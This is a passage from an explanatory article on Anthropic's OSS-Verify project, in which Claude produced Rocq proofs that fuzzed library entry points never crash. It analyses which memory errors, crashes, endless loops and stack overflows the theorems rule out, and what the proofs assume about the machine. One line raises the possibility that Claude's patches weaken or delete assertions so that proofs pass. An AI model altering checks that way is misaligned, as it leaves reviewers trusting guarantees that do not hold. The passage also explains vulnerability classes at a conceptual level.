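Outsiders can follow this process only partly. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the report. Anyone who later sees the report can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time it published the hash. In early November the list of hashes had 7,349 entries, but Anthropic reveals the project's name and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. The list also keeps withdrawn entries and, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, duplicates, so it has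 more entries than there are separate bugs, and a reader cannot use it to count how many bugs came from OSS-Verify.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has invited others to verify the work independently. According to EconoTimes, they can use the proofs for unchanged code, the unproved specifications and some trusted components.

For each of the 60 entry points with a published proof, an outsider can do this in four steps:

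1. Read the test code and the theorem, and confirm that the theorem says what Anthropic reports.
2. Compile the library and the test with the same tools and settings, and compare the result with the program in the theorem.
3. Run Rocq on the proof. Rocq can also list every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, which would expose a proof that had simply assumed the difficult part.
4. Compare the machine model with a real RISC-V computer, for instance by running the same instructions on both and looking for differences.

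The third step needs a lot of computing but little human judgement, because Rocq checks the proofs. At the average length of about 750,000 lines, the 60 proofs would total about 45 million lines. The other steps need people who understand the library, the compiler or the processor. The fourth step is worth the most effort, because all 239 theorems rely on the same machine model.

Other researchers can try to prove the unproved specifications with their own tools, or look for inputs that make the program crash. A proof or a crashing input would settle whether the specification holds for that entry point. If Anthropic publishes all of these specifications, anyone can count them and work out how often Claude succeeded.

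For the other 179 entry points, outsiders cannot rerun the check or look at the patches, so they have to rely on Anthropic's and Theorem's report that Rocq accepted the proofs. This material is probably being withheld for security reasons, since a patch shows where the bug is and an attacker could use it against anyone still running the old version. Anthropic should be able to publish more of the proofs as the maintainers release fixes.

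Until all the files are available, even simple facts about the full set are hard to confirm. Keles writes that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for the project, while other reports give 180 million lines of proof. The figures may count different things. Anyone with all the files could resolve the discrepancy in minutes.

No outside group appears to have published a re-check of the proofs by early December 2026. The closest work is the x86 project that Leip announced on 30 October. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started it in mid-September, before Anthropic's announcement, and built their own machine model in Lean. Their proofs support the general claim that current AI models, with expert guidance, can help prove properties of complete compiled programs. But they cannot confirm or refute any of the 239 theorems, because they cover different programs on a different processor.

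*Pre-QED* examines OSS-Verify directly, but its criticism is about the coverage of the tests. Chaudhuri and colleagues published the Lean development for their own project, which makes a complete check of it easier. They could do this partly because their proofs are about unmodified code, so there were no patches that could reveal an unfixed bug.

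## Which memory errors the proofs rule out

Which memory errors the theorems rule out depends largely on what AddressSanitizer can detect, because many memory errors do not stop a program by themselves. AddressSanitizer catches the most common and dangerous kinds but misses several others. OpenNET's description of the result as mathematical proofs that memory errors are absent from 123 libraries is therefore too broad, even if it is limited to the code that the fuzz tests reach.

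### How AddressSanitizer works

A C program can normally read or write anywhere in the memory that the operating system has given it, even outside the buffer the programmer intended. ASan keeps a record of which bytes the program may use and checks that record before each access. The compiler inserts the checks, and a runtime library replaces the usual functions for allocating and freeing memory with versions that update the record.

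The record is a table known as the shadow map, in which one byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. A value of 0 means that the program may use all eight. A value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, counting from the start of the group, and a negative value means that it may use none. Suppose the program is about to read or write *n* bytes at address *a*, where *n* is 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the map's value for that address is *k*. The check passes if:

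*k* = 0 or (*a* mod 8) + *n* ≤ *k*

If the check fails, the program jumps to code that prints an error report and stops.

For example, suppose a program reserves 13 bytes, starting at an address that is a multiple of 8. The map holds 0 for the first eight bytes and 5 for the next eight. Reading the last reserved byte, at position 12, gives 4 + 1 = 5, so the check passes. Reading one byte further gives 5 + 1 = 6, which is more than 5, so the program stops.

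This would not be enough if another object began soon after the buffer, because the map would show that object's bytes as usable. ASan therefore surrounds each object with guard zones, stretches of memory that no object may occupy. For memory that the program requests while it runs, the zones are normally 16 to 2,048 bytes long, with larger zones for larger objects. The compiler adds similar zones around local and global variables.

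ASan also delays the reuse of freed memory. When the program frees a block, ASan marks it as unusable and puts it in a queue called the quarantine. By default, once the queue holds more than 256 MB, ASan starts releasing blocks for reuse, oldest first. Until ASan releases a block, any checked access to it stops the program.

### From a check to a theorem

Each check in the instrumented binary ends in a branch that leads to either the memory access or the error report. "No memory error" can therefore be stated as "no run reaches the error report", which follows from the no-crash theorem.

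In symbols, let *U*ₜ be the set of bytes that the shadow map marks as usable at step *t* of a run. If a checked access at that step touches *n* bytes starting at address *a*, and they all lie in one group of eight, then for every input below the bound:

{*a*, *a* + 1, …, *a* + *n* − 1} ⊆ *U*ₜ

To prove this, Claude has to track the map as well as the program's own data, which makes the proof longer. For the 13-byte buffer, a suitable invariant would be that the map holds 0 and 5 for the buffer's two groups and that the position is always below 13.

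Anthropic also used such checks when it had Claude search for unknown vulnerabilities. It focused on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizer reports make those bugs easy to confirm, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running.

The theorem's value depends on how accurate the map is. If the runtime library marked a freed block as usable, every check on that block would pass and the theorem could still be true. The standard ASan runtime does not support fully static programs, and all 239 programs are static, so Anthropic and Theorem presumably adapted the runtime or wrote their own. Their guard zones and quarantine may therefore differ from the defaults, which would make the theorems somewhat stronger or weaker.

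### Errors that the checks catch

A heap overflow is an access beyond the edge of a block on the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. A write beyond the edge changes whatever is next to the block. If that is the address of a function the program will call later, an attacker may be able to take control of the program.

An overflowing read doesn't change memory, but it can disclose secrets. Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* (2026) gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. The bug had been in deployed code for two years when a Google researcher found it in 2014. Anyone on the internet could use it to read 64 KB of a server's memory at a time, as often as they liked, and so collect private keys and passwords.

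For heap blocks, the theorem rules out every checked access to a guard zone. This includes any overflow, of any length, that moves byte by byte from inside a block, because the first byte past the block fails the check.

In a stack buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a local array. The stack holds local variables and usually the address where the program should continue when the function ends, so an attacker may be able to use the overflow to replace that address and choose what the program does next. The theorem rules out accesses to the guard zones around local variables, so a continuous write can't reach the address. Programmers also use "stack overflow" to mean running out of stack space, which is a different failure.

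Global variables exist for as long as the program runs, and many of them are fixed tables. Reading past the end of a table can give the program a wrong value or disclose the contents of the variable next to it, and an out-of-bounds write can change a setting that the rest of the program relies on. The theorem rules out accesses to the guard zones between these variables.

In a use after free, the program uses a block of memory that it has already freed. The allocator may have since assigned that memory to a new object. If an attacker can choose the new object's contents, the program may treat those contents as its own trusted data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56131*, about such a bug in libexpat, lists information disclosure, data corruption and denial of service as possible results.

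The theorem rules out any checked access to a quarantined block, but only in situations that the fuzz test creates. The bug that Red Hat describes involves resuming a paused parser, so a proof about a test that never resumes a parser would not rule it out.

Local variables can cause a similar error. A function may give out the address of a local variable, and the program may use that address after the function has returned and its stack memory has been reused. ASan can detect this by keeping such variables in separate memory for a while. Whether it does depends on the compiler's version and settings, so whether the theorem covers this error depends on them too.

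A double free occurs when a program frees the same block twice. This can damage the allocator's records and cause it to give the same memory to two objects, which an attacker can exploit in much the same way as a use after free. ASan's freeing function first checks that the block is in use. The theorem therefore rules out freeing a block still in the quarantine or an address that the allocator never supplied.

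A second free is harder to catch once the block has left the quarantine. If the memory now belongs to a new object, ASan treats the second free as an ordinary request to free that object. But the new object then goes into the quarantine, so ASan will normally stop the program the next time it uses the object. The run can finish normally only if the program doesn't use or free the object again before its memory becomes available again.

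### Two bugs that proof attempts exposed

The libexpat bug that Claude found, CVE-2026-56132, is a heap overflow. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56132 (GCVE-0-2026-56132)* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, traces it to the code that reads the declarations at the start of an XML document. This code keeps some of its data in an array called the scaffold, which it resizes as needed. In versions before 2.8.2, libexpat mishandles the resizing when several parsers share the data, and an access can go past the end of the array.

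According to Red Hat's *Bug 2490669 (CVE-2026-56132)* (2026), the bug could allow arbitrary code execution, which means an attacker could run code of their choice. But the bug does not seem easy to exploit. Oracle's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026) lists a preliminary severity score of 6.9 out of 10, because the damage could be serious but an attack would be complex and require local access. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the bug in June.

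CIRCL's entry classifies the bug as incorrect synchronization, which usually means that threads interfere with one another. But the machine model has only one thread, so if an attempted proof exposed the bug, one thread must be enough to trigger it. The fuzzers were already using ASan, which is designed to catch this kind of overflow, but they had never produced an input that triggered it.

This is also one of the bugs whose fix has reached users. It became public on 19 June, four months before Anthropic announced the proofs. Debian's *CVE-2026-56132* lists fixed packages for every release it covers, although users of the older bookworm release get the fix only through security updates.

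The other bug was in a decompressor, a program that expands compressed data. One of its counters underflows, or drops below the smallest value it can hold, only on a rare input of about 20 MB. In a typical 32-bit counter that cannot be negative, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4,294,967,295. C defines this result, so UBSan does not normally report it. The result is dangerous if the program then uses it as a length or a position in memory.

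An input of 20 MB is far above the default length limits of libFuzzer and AFL++, and raising those limits would not help much. If the test processes 100 MB per second, the fuzzer can try five inputs of this size per second, or about 430,000 a day, a negligible share of those possible. Coverage guidance doesn't help either, because it favors inputs that reach new code. Small inputs already reach the line that lowers the counter, so an input that brings the counter closer to zero adds no coverage.

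To see how a proof attempt can find such a bug, suppose a decompressor has a counter that starts at 20 million. Each zero byte in the input lowers it by 1, and any other byte resets it to 20 million. The counter underflows only if the input contains more than 20 million zero bytes in a row.

To prove that this never happens, Claude would need an invariant that keeps the counter above zero before every subtraction. "The counter is at least 1" does not work, because a zero byte can take the counter from 1 to 0. The counter is also always at least 20 million minus the number of bytes read so far, but this bound is too weak because an input can have more than 60 million bytes. Claude would then have to prove that a long enough run of zero bytes cannot occur, and trying to prove this leads directly to the input that breaks the program.

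If the theorem had covered only inputs below 16 MB, the same invariant would have been enough, because the counter could not have fallen below about 4 million. The proof would have succeeded and the bug would have stayed hidden, so a generous input bound can help expose bugs.

### Errors that can remain

The specification does not appear to count any memory errors beyond those the sanitizer detects, so the theorem does not rule out a memory error that passes every check and lets the program exit normally.

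However, the theorem rules out more errors than any amount of testing with ASan could detect. The theorem is false if ASan would catch an error on even one allowed input, so an error can remain only if ASan would miss it on every allowed input. This makes some of ASan's well-known gaps much smaller.

ASan doesn't detect an overflow that stays inside one object, because it records whether a byte is usable but not which part of the object it belongs to. For example, a 20-byte record might hold a 16-byte name followed by a 4-byte number that gives the user's permissions. Copying an 18-byte name into the record overwrites half of the permissions, and ASan detects nothing. But if the program copies names of any length, a 21-byte name runs into the guard zone, so the theorem is false and the proof attempt should expose the bug.

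The theorem can still be true if the programmer limited the copy to 20 bytes, perhaps by using the record's size instead of the name's. Every overflow then stays inside the record, but it may still let an attacker change the permissions. UBSan can catch some of these overflows, because it checks for positions beyond the end of an array whose size the compiler can determine. That check does not help when the program passes the array's address to a general copying function, which has no information about the array's size.

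An access can also jump over a guard zone into another valid object. Suppose a buffer of size *s* is followed by a guard zone of length *g*. The theorem implies that no allowed input makes the program access a position from *s* to *s* + *g* − 1. If allowed inputs can make the program access every position from 0 up to some maximum, that maximum must be below *s*, since otherwise some allowed input would lead to an access at *s*. An attacker who can choose the position freely therefore cannot get outside the buffer.

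The proof can miss the error only if every out-of-bounds position the program could access lies outside the guard zone. Suppose an image has rows of 5,000 bytes and the program reads only the byte at position 3,000 in each row. If it reads one row too many, the access lands 3,000 bytes past the end of the image, beyond a 2,048-byte guard zone and possibly inside another object.

The quarantine has a similar weakness, because ASan cannot recognise an old pointer once the memory belongs to a new object. The theorem can fail to exclude a use after free only if every input that causes it first makes the program free enough memory to push the block out of the quarantine. If a program frees no more than 256 MB in total during a run, the default quarantine releases nothing, and the theorem excludes every checked use after free. Small parsers often stay below that total on ordinary documents, but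 some may exceed it on inputs near 64 MB.

Reads of uninitialised memory are a more serious omission. If a program allocates a block of memory and reads it before writing to it, it gets whatever was there before, which could include part of a password. ASan doesn't report such a read on any input, because the program is allowed to access those bytes, so covering more inputs does not help. A separate tool, MemorySanitizer, tracks which bytes have a defined value. A specification that used it could exclude these reads, but would require another binary and another proof.

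A few smaller gaps come from the way the checks work:

- The check looks only at the group of eight bytes in which an access starts. A 4-byte write at position 6 of an 8-byte buffer passes, even though its last two bytes fall outside the buffer. Compilers normally place data so that accesses don't straddle two groups, so this is rare.
- Some libraries request a large block and divide it among many small objects themselves. libexpat does this for many of the strings it reads. Unless the library tells ASan about the divisions, an overflow from one string into the next looks like an ordinary access to the block.
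- Handwritten assembly code has no checks, because the compiler did not generate its instructions. A stray access there makes the theorem false only if it leads to a crash or some other forbidden ending.

### Whether the result holds for ordinary builds

Claude's proofs cover programs that almost nobody runs. These programs contain sanitizer checks, run on RISC-V and use musl, a small C library. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most users have x86 or ARM builds, which load the larger glibc library separately.

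The result is probably still useful to these users, because both builds come largely from the same source code. If an input made the ordinary build write past a buffer, the instrumented build would usually attempt the same write on that input, and ASan would stop it. The theorem rules out such a stop. This argument fails when the two builds contain different code or behave differently before the error.

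A library's x86 and RISC-V builds can differ. In C, whether a plain `char` can be negative depends on the platform, and it can on x86 but not on RISC-V. A byte with the value 233 becomes −23 on x86, so a program that uses it as a position in a table reads from before the table's start. The same code compiled for RISC-V reads position 233, which may be valid. Some libraries also have handwritten x86 versions of their busiest functions, which a RISC-V build leaves out.

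The C libraries also differ a lot. Leip compares their versions of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version has 14 instructions when compiled for RISC-V, while the version that glibc selects for the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316, including 45 jumps. A proof about musl's `strcmp` therefore establishes nothing about glibc's. On x86, glibc also tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before a plain C program's own code starts.

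OSS-Fuzz compiles libraries with a setting that marks the build as intended for fuzzing. In some libraries, this setting skips checksums or replaces random values with fixed ones. If OSS-Verify kept this setting, the proved program may leave out code that the released version contains.

The sanitizer build and the ordinary build can also behave differently when the program performs an undefined operation that the sanitizers miss, such as reading uninitialised memory. The compiler may treat that operation differently in each build. Even without compiler optimisation, the proof covers what the program does with the pattern that ASan puts in new blocks, and those blocks will contain something else in the ordinary build.

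One way to make the step rigorous is to prove that the two binaries correspond. This requires a relation between their states and two facts:

1. The two programs start in related states.
2. Whenever the ordinary program takes a step from a related state, the instrumented program can take one or more steps, including any checks, that lead to related states again.

If the relation also matches each memory access in the ordinary program with a checked access to the same part of the same object, the theorem applies to the ordinary program too. An invalid access there would match a checked access that fails its check, and Claude has proved that no check fails.

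Defining the relation is the difficult part. Guard zones move objects to different addresses, so the relation has to match addresses in one program with addresses in the other. That works only if the program's behaviour does not depend on the addresses themselves. It would be easier to start by deleting only the checks from the instrumented binary. Since the checks never fail, deleting them should change nothing important. But the result would still be a RISC-V program with ASan's memory layout, and relating it to an ordinary x86 build would take further steps.

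Another option is to compile the libraries with CompCert, the C compiler with its own proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes it as a realistic compiler that optimises its output, so the compiled programs need not be slow. CompCert's guarantee applies to source code that performs no undefined operations. The existing theorems do not establish that about any of the libraries, because an undefined operation can pass every sanitizer check, so the source code would first need a separate proof.

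People could instead run the instrumented program, but ASan roughly doubles the running time and uses much more memory. Its developers also warn against using it in released software, since they did not design the runtime to withstand attacks.

The most direct solution is to prove memory safety for the ordinary binary. Without the sanitizer's checks, the specification has to define which memory each part of the program may use. A common way to do this is separation logic, a method for reasoning about programs that divide memory among their parts. A rule against every read outside an object would reject code that works correctly, because fast text functions often read a whole block of bytes at once, including harmless bytes past the end of the text.

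Chaudhuri and colleagues proved properties of ordinary ARM machine code in Signal's library, so proofs without a sanitizer are feasible for at least one important library.

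## Crashes, failed assertions and running out of stack

A program can fail without accessing memory it shouldn't. It may reach an instruction the processor can't execute, stop itself on purpose, or run out of stack. The no-crash property also covers these failures because it specifies how a run must end instead of listing possible causes.

### Which endings count as crashes

A Linux program normally ends by making a system call, a request to the operating system, to close its own process. The requirement to "exit normally", as EconoTimes words it, divides the possible endings as follows:

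| How the run ends | Status under the theorem |
|---|---|
| The entry point returns and the program exits | Allowed |
| The operating system stops the program after an illegal access or instruction | Forbidden |
| A sanitizer check fails and stops the program | Forbidden |
| An assertion fails, or the code calls `abort` for another reason | Forbidden |
| A C++ exception reaches the top of the program and nothing catches it | Forbidden |
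| The library itself ends the program with an error code | Unclear |
| The run never ends | Forbidden, if "exit normally" has its usual meaning |

Linux gives a program memory in pages, usually 4,096 bytes each. If the program accesses a page it doesn't have or writes to a read-only page, Linux stops it. The most common cause is a null pointer, which holds the address zero. C programs use it to mean "no object". Linux keeps the lowest addresses empty so that using a null pointer normally crashes the program.

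Which instructions are illegal depends on the processor. On x86, dividing a whole number by zero raises an error, and Linux stops the program. On RISC-V, the division produces a number with every bit set, and the program continues. A theorem about RISC-V crashes alone would therefore allow a division by zero that crashes the same library on an ordinary PC. UBSan closes this gap if the build includes its check for division by zero, as OSS-Fuzz's usual settings do, and if a failed check stops the program instead of only printing a warning.

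A library may deliberately crash by calling `abort` when it finds that its own data makes no sense, since continuing could be worse. This can protect a server's data, but it takes the server offline, and an attacker who can trigger the crash at will can keep the server offline. The theorem excludes every such call that the fuzz test can reach.

C++ programs often report errors by throwing an exception, which passes up through the unfinished function calls until one of them catches it. For example, the standard function `std::stoi`, which turns text into a number, throws an exception if the text is "abc". If nothing catches the exception, C++ ends the program, normally by calling `abort`. The theorem rules out this ending, but many fuzz tests catch the exceptions that a library throws on invalid input, because the library's developers consider them correct behaviour. A proof about such a test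 allows the library to throw those exceptions, so an application that doesn't catch them can crash on an input that the proof covers.

A library can also end the program by calling `exit`. The default error handler in libjpeg, a library that reads JPEG images, does this on a serious error. libFuzzer reports such an exit as a failure, but EconoTimes does not specify whether the theorem rules it out. If the theorem allowed any exit code, an image library could end the program on every damaged image and still satisfy the property.

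The allowed endings can differ a good deal between projects. In the x86 theorem that Leip describes, every run that reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code starts, must end in a specified way. But the process may crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, as long as it stays within limits on its behavior, such as what it writes to its output. A program that always crashed during startup could therefore satisfy the theorem. This is a small weakness, because running the program once would rule that out for the machine used. But a reader would not guess it from the phrase "no crash".

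### What a failed assertion can reveal

In C, a programmer writes `assert` followed by a condition that should be true at that point. If the condition is false, the program prints a message and calls `abort`. A proof that no run ends this way therefore shows that every assertion in the proved program is true whenever the program reaches it, on every allowed input.

How much this adds depends on the assertions the programmers wrote. The core of the database SQLite contains more than 6,000, while some small parsers have none. Most assertions inside a library check something simple, such as whether a position is smaller than the length of an array.

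The compiler setting `NDEBUG` removes all standard assertions from a C program, and many projects use it for their releases. The theorem does not cover assertions that the build removed. If the build kept them, the proof gives some support for removing them later, because a check that never fails has no effect unless evaluating its condition changes something.

Assertions in the entry point itself can check much more, because the author of a fuzz test can compare the library's output with the correct output. The following two tests from OSS-Fuzz projects show the range of what such assertions can check, though Claude may or may not have proved them.

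One belongs to zlib. It compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that this gives back the original. If *c* is compression and *u* is decompression, a no-crash proof for this test would establish, for every input *x* that the test accepts:

*u*(*c*(*x*)) = *x*

This is functional correctness, the same kind of guarantee that the lean-zip project proved. It rules out any compressor that loses information, because two different inputs cannot have the same compressed form. It does not show that *c* makes anything smaller, or that *u* can read files from other compressors. The test also skips inputs larger than 1 MiB, so the guarantee would stop at that size despite the 64 MB bound.

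The other test belongs to nlohmann/json, a C++ library for JSON. It parses the input, writes the parsed data out as text, parses that text and writes it out again. It then asserts that the two written texts are the same. With *p* for parsing and *w* for writing, a proof would establish, for every *x* that gets as far as the comparison:

*w*(*p*(*w*(*p*(*x*)))) = *w*(*p*(*x*))

This is much weaker, though it looks similar, because the test never compares anything with the original input. If the parser read every number as zero, both texts would contain the same zeros and the assertion would hold. The proof would still be useful because it would show that the library can read its own output and that the output is stable, but it would not show that the library had read the document correctly.

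Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET names a proved entry point with a comparison like zlib's, and the test for cJSON's parser has none. Some of the 239 entry points probably do have one. Their theorems would be considerably stronger than the rest, but a reader could learn this only from the test code.

Assertions may also explain some of the logic errors that OpenNET reports among Claude's findings. An ordinary logic error doesn't end a run, but it can make an assertion false. Deleting a failed assertion makes the theorem easier to satisfy, whether the assertion or the code was wrong. Reviewers of Claude's patches should therefore look for removed or weakened assertions.

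### Whether every run finishes

A program in an endless loop never crashes. A theorem could therefore forbid bad endings without requiring the program to end:

∀ *r* ∈ Runs(*P*, *x*): *r* is finite ⟹ last(*r*) ∈ *A*

A program that only loops forever satisfies this statement, because it has no finite runs. The stronger version, "*r* is finite and last(*r*) ∈ *A*", requires every run to finish. Computer scientists call the weaker version partial correctness and the stronger one total correctness.

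EconoTimes' wording implies the stronger version, but OpenNET's summary, that no failures occur in the program, fits either version. Anyone relying on a proof to rule out endless loops should therefore check the Rocq statement.

The difference matters for denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker tries to make a system unavailable. Suppose a file consists of records, each starting with a byte that gives the record's total length. A parser reads that byte, processes the record and moves forward by that length. If the length is 0, the parser stays where it is and reads the same record forever. A file containing a single zero byte would occupy a processor core until someone stopped the program, and a few such files could disable a server.

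The weaker theorem is true of this parser, but an attempt to prove the stronger one would probably expose the bug. The proof would need a measure of progress that falls with each repetition. The obvious choice is the number of unread bytes, which does not fall when the length is 0.

A proof that every run finishes does not usefully limit how long a run can take. A loop that counts from zero to 2⁶⁴ at a billion steps per second finishes, but takes about 580 years.

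libexpat had a more realistic problem of this sort, CVE-2023-52425. When a long piece of markup arrived in several parts, older versions of the parser went back to its beginning each time another part came in. As an illustration, take one piece of markup of 64 million bytes that arrives 1,000 bytes at a time. The parser handles 1,000 bytes, then 2,000, then 3,000 and so on, 64,000 times in all:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 64,000) ≈ 2.05 × 10¹² bytes

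That is about 32,000 times the size of the input. At 100 MB per second, the work takes almost six hours instead of less than a second. The slow parser never crashes and always finishes, so it would satisfy even the stronger theorem.

Fuzzing is stricter here on the inputs that it tries, because OSS-Fuzz normally reports any input that takes longer than 25 seconds. A theorem could include a similar limit by bounding the number of steps, for instance:

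length(*r*) ≤ *a* · |*x*| + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are fixed numbers, so the bound means that the work grows at most linearly with the size of the input. The measure *m* in a termination proof also bounds the number of steps, since it falls by at least 1 each time, but that bound can be large. Proving a tight bound would take extra work, and some libraries would not meet it because they are slow on unusual inputs.

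### When memory runs out

A C program usually requests memory with the function `malloc`, which returns a null pointer if it can't supply any. A library that uses the result without checking it will then crash. Whether the theorem rules out this mistake depends on when the modelled computer refuses a request:

- If it never refuses, the program never has to handle a refusal, and a missing check is harmless. Leip's theorem takes this approach by assuming that Linux never refuses `brk` or `mmap`, the two system calls through which a program gets more memory.
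- If it may refuse any request, the proof has to cover a refusal at every point, so a missing check can make the theorem false.
- If it refuses only after the program has used a fixed amount, the proof covers a refusal only where some allowed input can use up that amount.

EconoTimes reports a fixed memory budget, which best fits the last of these. It does not specify what happens when a program exceeds the budget, and the meaning of the theorem depends on that. By default, ASan stops a program with an error report when it cannot supply memory, but it can be set to return a null pointer instead.

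If exceeding the budget stops the program, each theorem also bounds memory use, because no allowed input can exceed the budget. That bound would be valuable against decompression bombs, small files that expand enormously. Data in zlib's format can expand to about 1,000 times its compressed size, so an input just under 64 MB could produce over 60 GB. A test that kept all of this output in memory could not satisfy such a theorem unless the budget were huge or the test limited the output.

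If `malloc` returns a null pointer instead, the theorem covers how the library handles the failed allocation, but only in places where an input can exhaust the budget. The theorem would still be true if a library didn't check whether its first allocation succeeded, because that allocation always succeeds in the model. The same library could crash on a device with very little free memory.

C++ code usually requests memory with `new`, which throws an exception when it fails. For a C++ entry point, Claude therefore had to show either that the memory budget was sufficient or that something caught the exception, unless allocation never fails in the model.

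Real Linux systems often behave differently from all of these models. Linux may grant a request for memory before that memory is available, and later kill a process when memory runs short. No check in the library can prevent this, so a program in a container with a small memory limit could be killed while processing an input that the proof covers.

Memory leaks cause the same problem more slowly. A program leaks memory when it loses track of a block without freeing it, which rarely matters in a single short run. LeakSanitizer, a companion to ASan, can report leaks when a program exits, but neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET mentions it. Without such a check, the theorem would be true of a library that leaked 1 KB per request, and a server using it would lose about 1 GB after a million requests.

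### Running out of stack in cpp-httplib

On Linux, a program's main thread usually has at most 8 MB of stack. A program that runs past the end of its stack normally hits a memory page it isn't allowed to access, and the operating system terminates it. The theorem rules out this crash, so Claude had to show that no allowed input leads to enough nested calls to overflow the stack.

If the deepest nesting of a function that calls itself is *d*, each call uses at most *f* bytes and the rest of the program uses at most *c* bytes at the same time, it is enough to prove:

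*c* + *d* · *f* ≤ *S*

where *S* is the size of the stack. The compiled code determines *f*, so *d* is usually the hard part. For cJSON, the library's own limit of 1,000 levels settles it. In cpp-httplib, the library for web clients and servers, there was no such counter to rely on. Claude instead had to prove a fact about a data structure in the C++ standard library.

cpp-httplib stores the parameters of a web request, such as the search terms in a web address, in a standard C++ container called a multimap. The usual implementations of a multimap use a binary tree, in which each entry has up to two branches below it. Names that come earlier in the alphabet go to the left and later ones to the right. To free the tree, the standard library uses a function that calls itself on the branches, so the nesting can be as deep as the tree is high.

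In a simple binary tree, the sender of the request would control that height. If the names arrived in alphabetical order, each new entry would go to the right of the one before, and the tree would become a single long chain. The standard library prevents this with a red-black tree, which rearranges itself as entries arrive. It gives each entry a colour and keeps three rules:

1. The top entry is black.
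2. A red entry never has another red entry directly below it.
3. Every path from the top to an empty position passes the same number of black entries, *b*.

These rules limit the height *h*, the number of entries on the longest path. By rule 3, every path has at least *b* entries, so the first *b* levels of the tree have no gaps. Those levels hold 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵇ⁻¹ = 2ᵇ − 1 entries. If the tree has *n* entries in total, *n* is at least 2ᵇ − 1, which means that *b* is at most log₂(*n* + 1). By rules 1 and 2, at least half of the entries on any path are black, so *h* is at most 2*b*. Therefore:

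*h* ≤ 2 · log₂(*n* + 1)

If a red-black tree has a million entries and the function that frees it uses 100 bytes of stack per call, the bound is 2 × log₂(1,000,001) ≈ 39.9. The tree therefore has at most 39 levels, and freeing it takes about 4 KB of stack. A chain of a million entries would need about 100 MB, more than twelve times the usual limit. Even if every byte of a 64 MB input created an entry, the tree would have at most 51 levels.

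This argument has been in textbooks for decades. Claude had to prove that the compiled instructions preserve the rules, which is much harder. Each entry is a block of memory that holds a colour, the data and the addresses of the entry's neighbours in the tree. A new entry starts red, so it may break rule 2. The code repairs this by changing colours and moving entries, one memory write at a time. The tree breaks the rules during the repair, and the invariant has to describe exactly how at each instruction. The proof must also show that no other part of the program overwrites these blocks.

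The work may be useful beyond cpp-httplib. In the GNU version of the C++ standard library, one compiled function rebalances the trees for every kind of map and set, so a proof about that function could apply to many C++ programs.

Claude needed only the height bound, which is the part of the tree's correctness that affects the stack. The bound does not show that the tree works as a container. The three rules do not cover the order of the entries, so the bound would hold even if the code put every name in the wrong place and could never find it again.

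Other nested calls need separate reasoning, and some have no such bound. The GNU library's matcher for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, can call itself for each character it matches, so a long enough text can exhaust the stack. If an entry point used this matcher, Claude would have to show that the text is always short enough, or change the code.

The proof also depends on how much stack the program has when it calls the library. A cpp-httplib server normally handles requests in separate threads, whose stacks can be much smaller than the main thread's. With musl, a new thread gets 128 KB by default. A tree of 51 levels would still fit easily, but a function that needs several megabytes of stack would run out and crash. The sanitizers partly offset this, because their guard zones usually make each call use more stack in the proved program than in an ordinary build.

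## The machine and operating conditions the proofs assume

All the proofs, including the stack argument for cpp-httplib, depend on the computer as well as the code. Each theorem is about a program running on a modelled RISC-V processor with a simplified Linux, one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The program is statically linked with the musl C library.

If Real(*P*, *x*) is the set of runs that a real computer can produce for program *P* and input *x*, the theorem applies to that computer when:

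Real(*P*, *x*) ⊆ Runs(*P*, *x*)

The model must allow everything that can really happen. It may also allow things that never happen, which only makes the proof harder. If the model leaves out something that does happen, the theorem can be true while the real program crashes.

### What can go wrong when a condition fails

A processor model specifies how each instruction changes the registers and memory. The same C code can give a different result on a processor with different instructions. Suppose a parser reads the number 10³⁰⁰ from a file and converts it to a 32-bit integer. The parser rejects results above 100 and uses any other result as a position in a table. The number is too large for the integer, and C leaves the conversion undefined. On RISC-V the result is 2,147,483,647, which the parser rejects. On x86 it is −2,147,483,648, which passes the check, so the parser reads memory far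 before the table. UBSan has a check for this conversion. Without that check, the theorem could be true on RISC-V while the library crashed on an x86 PC.

Switching compilers can expose a bug even on the same processor. If two arguments of a C function call are themselves function calls, the compiler may choose which to run first. Suppose a parser calls `check(read_length(p), bytes_left(p))`, where `read_length` reads one byte and moves past it. Clang runs `read_length` first, so `bytes_left` counts only the bytes after the length. GCC often runs `bytes_left` first, which makes the count one too high, and the parser may then read one byte past the end of its input. No sanitizer reports the ordering itself, because C permits both orders.

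The Linux model has to specify what each system call may return. For example, `read` may supply fewer bytes than the program asked for. If the model always supplied the full number, Claude could prove a program secure even though it never checks how many bytes it received. On a real computer, that program might treat old data in its buffer as part of the file. Leaving a system call out of the model is safer, because a program that makes the missing call gets stuck in the model, and a stuck run counts as a failure under the theorem.

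OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour as risks that the proofs leave out. The typical failure with threads is a data race, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. For example, many libraries count the users of an object and free it when the count reaches zero. If the count is 2 and one thread adds a user while another removes one, both may read 2 before either writes its result. One then writes 3 and the other writes 1. If the 1 is written last, the count is 1 although the object has two users. When one of them finishes, the count reaches zero and the program frees the object, but the other user goes on using the freed memory.

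With one thread, these six instructions always leave the count at 2. Two threads can run them in 20 orders, and only two of those give the right count. For two threads with 100 instructions each, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ orders, which helps explain why Theorem's model has only one thread. A proof that assumes one thread is still relevant to many multithreaded applications, because threads cannot interfere with each other inside the library's code if each has its own parser and the library keeps no shared data.

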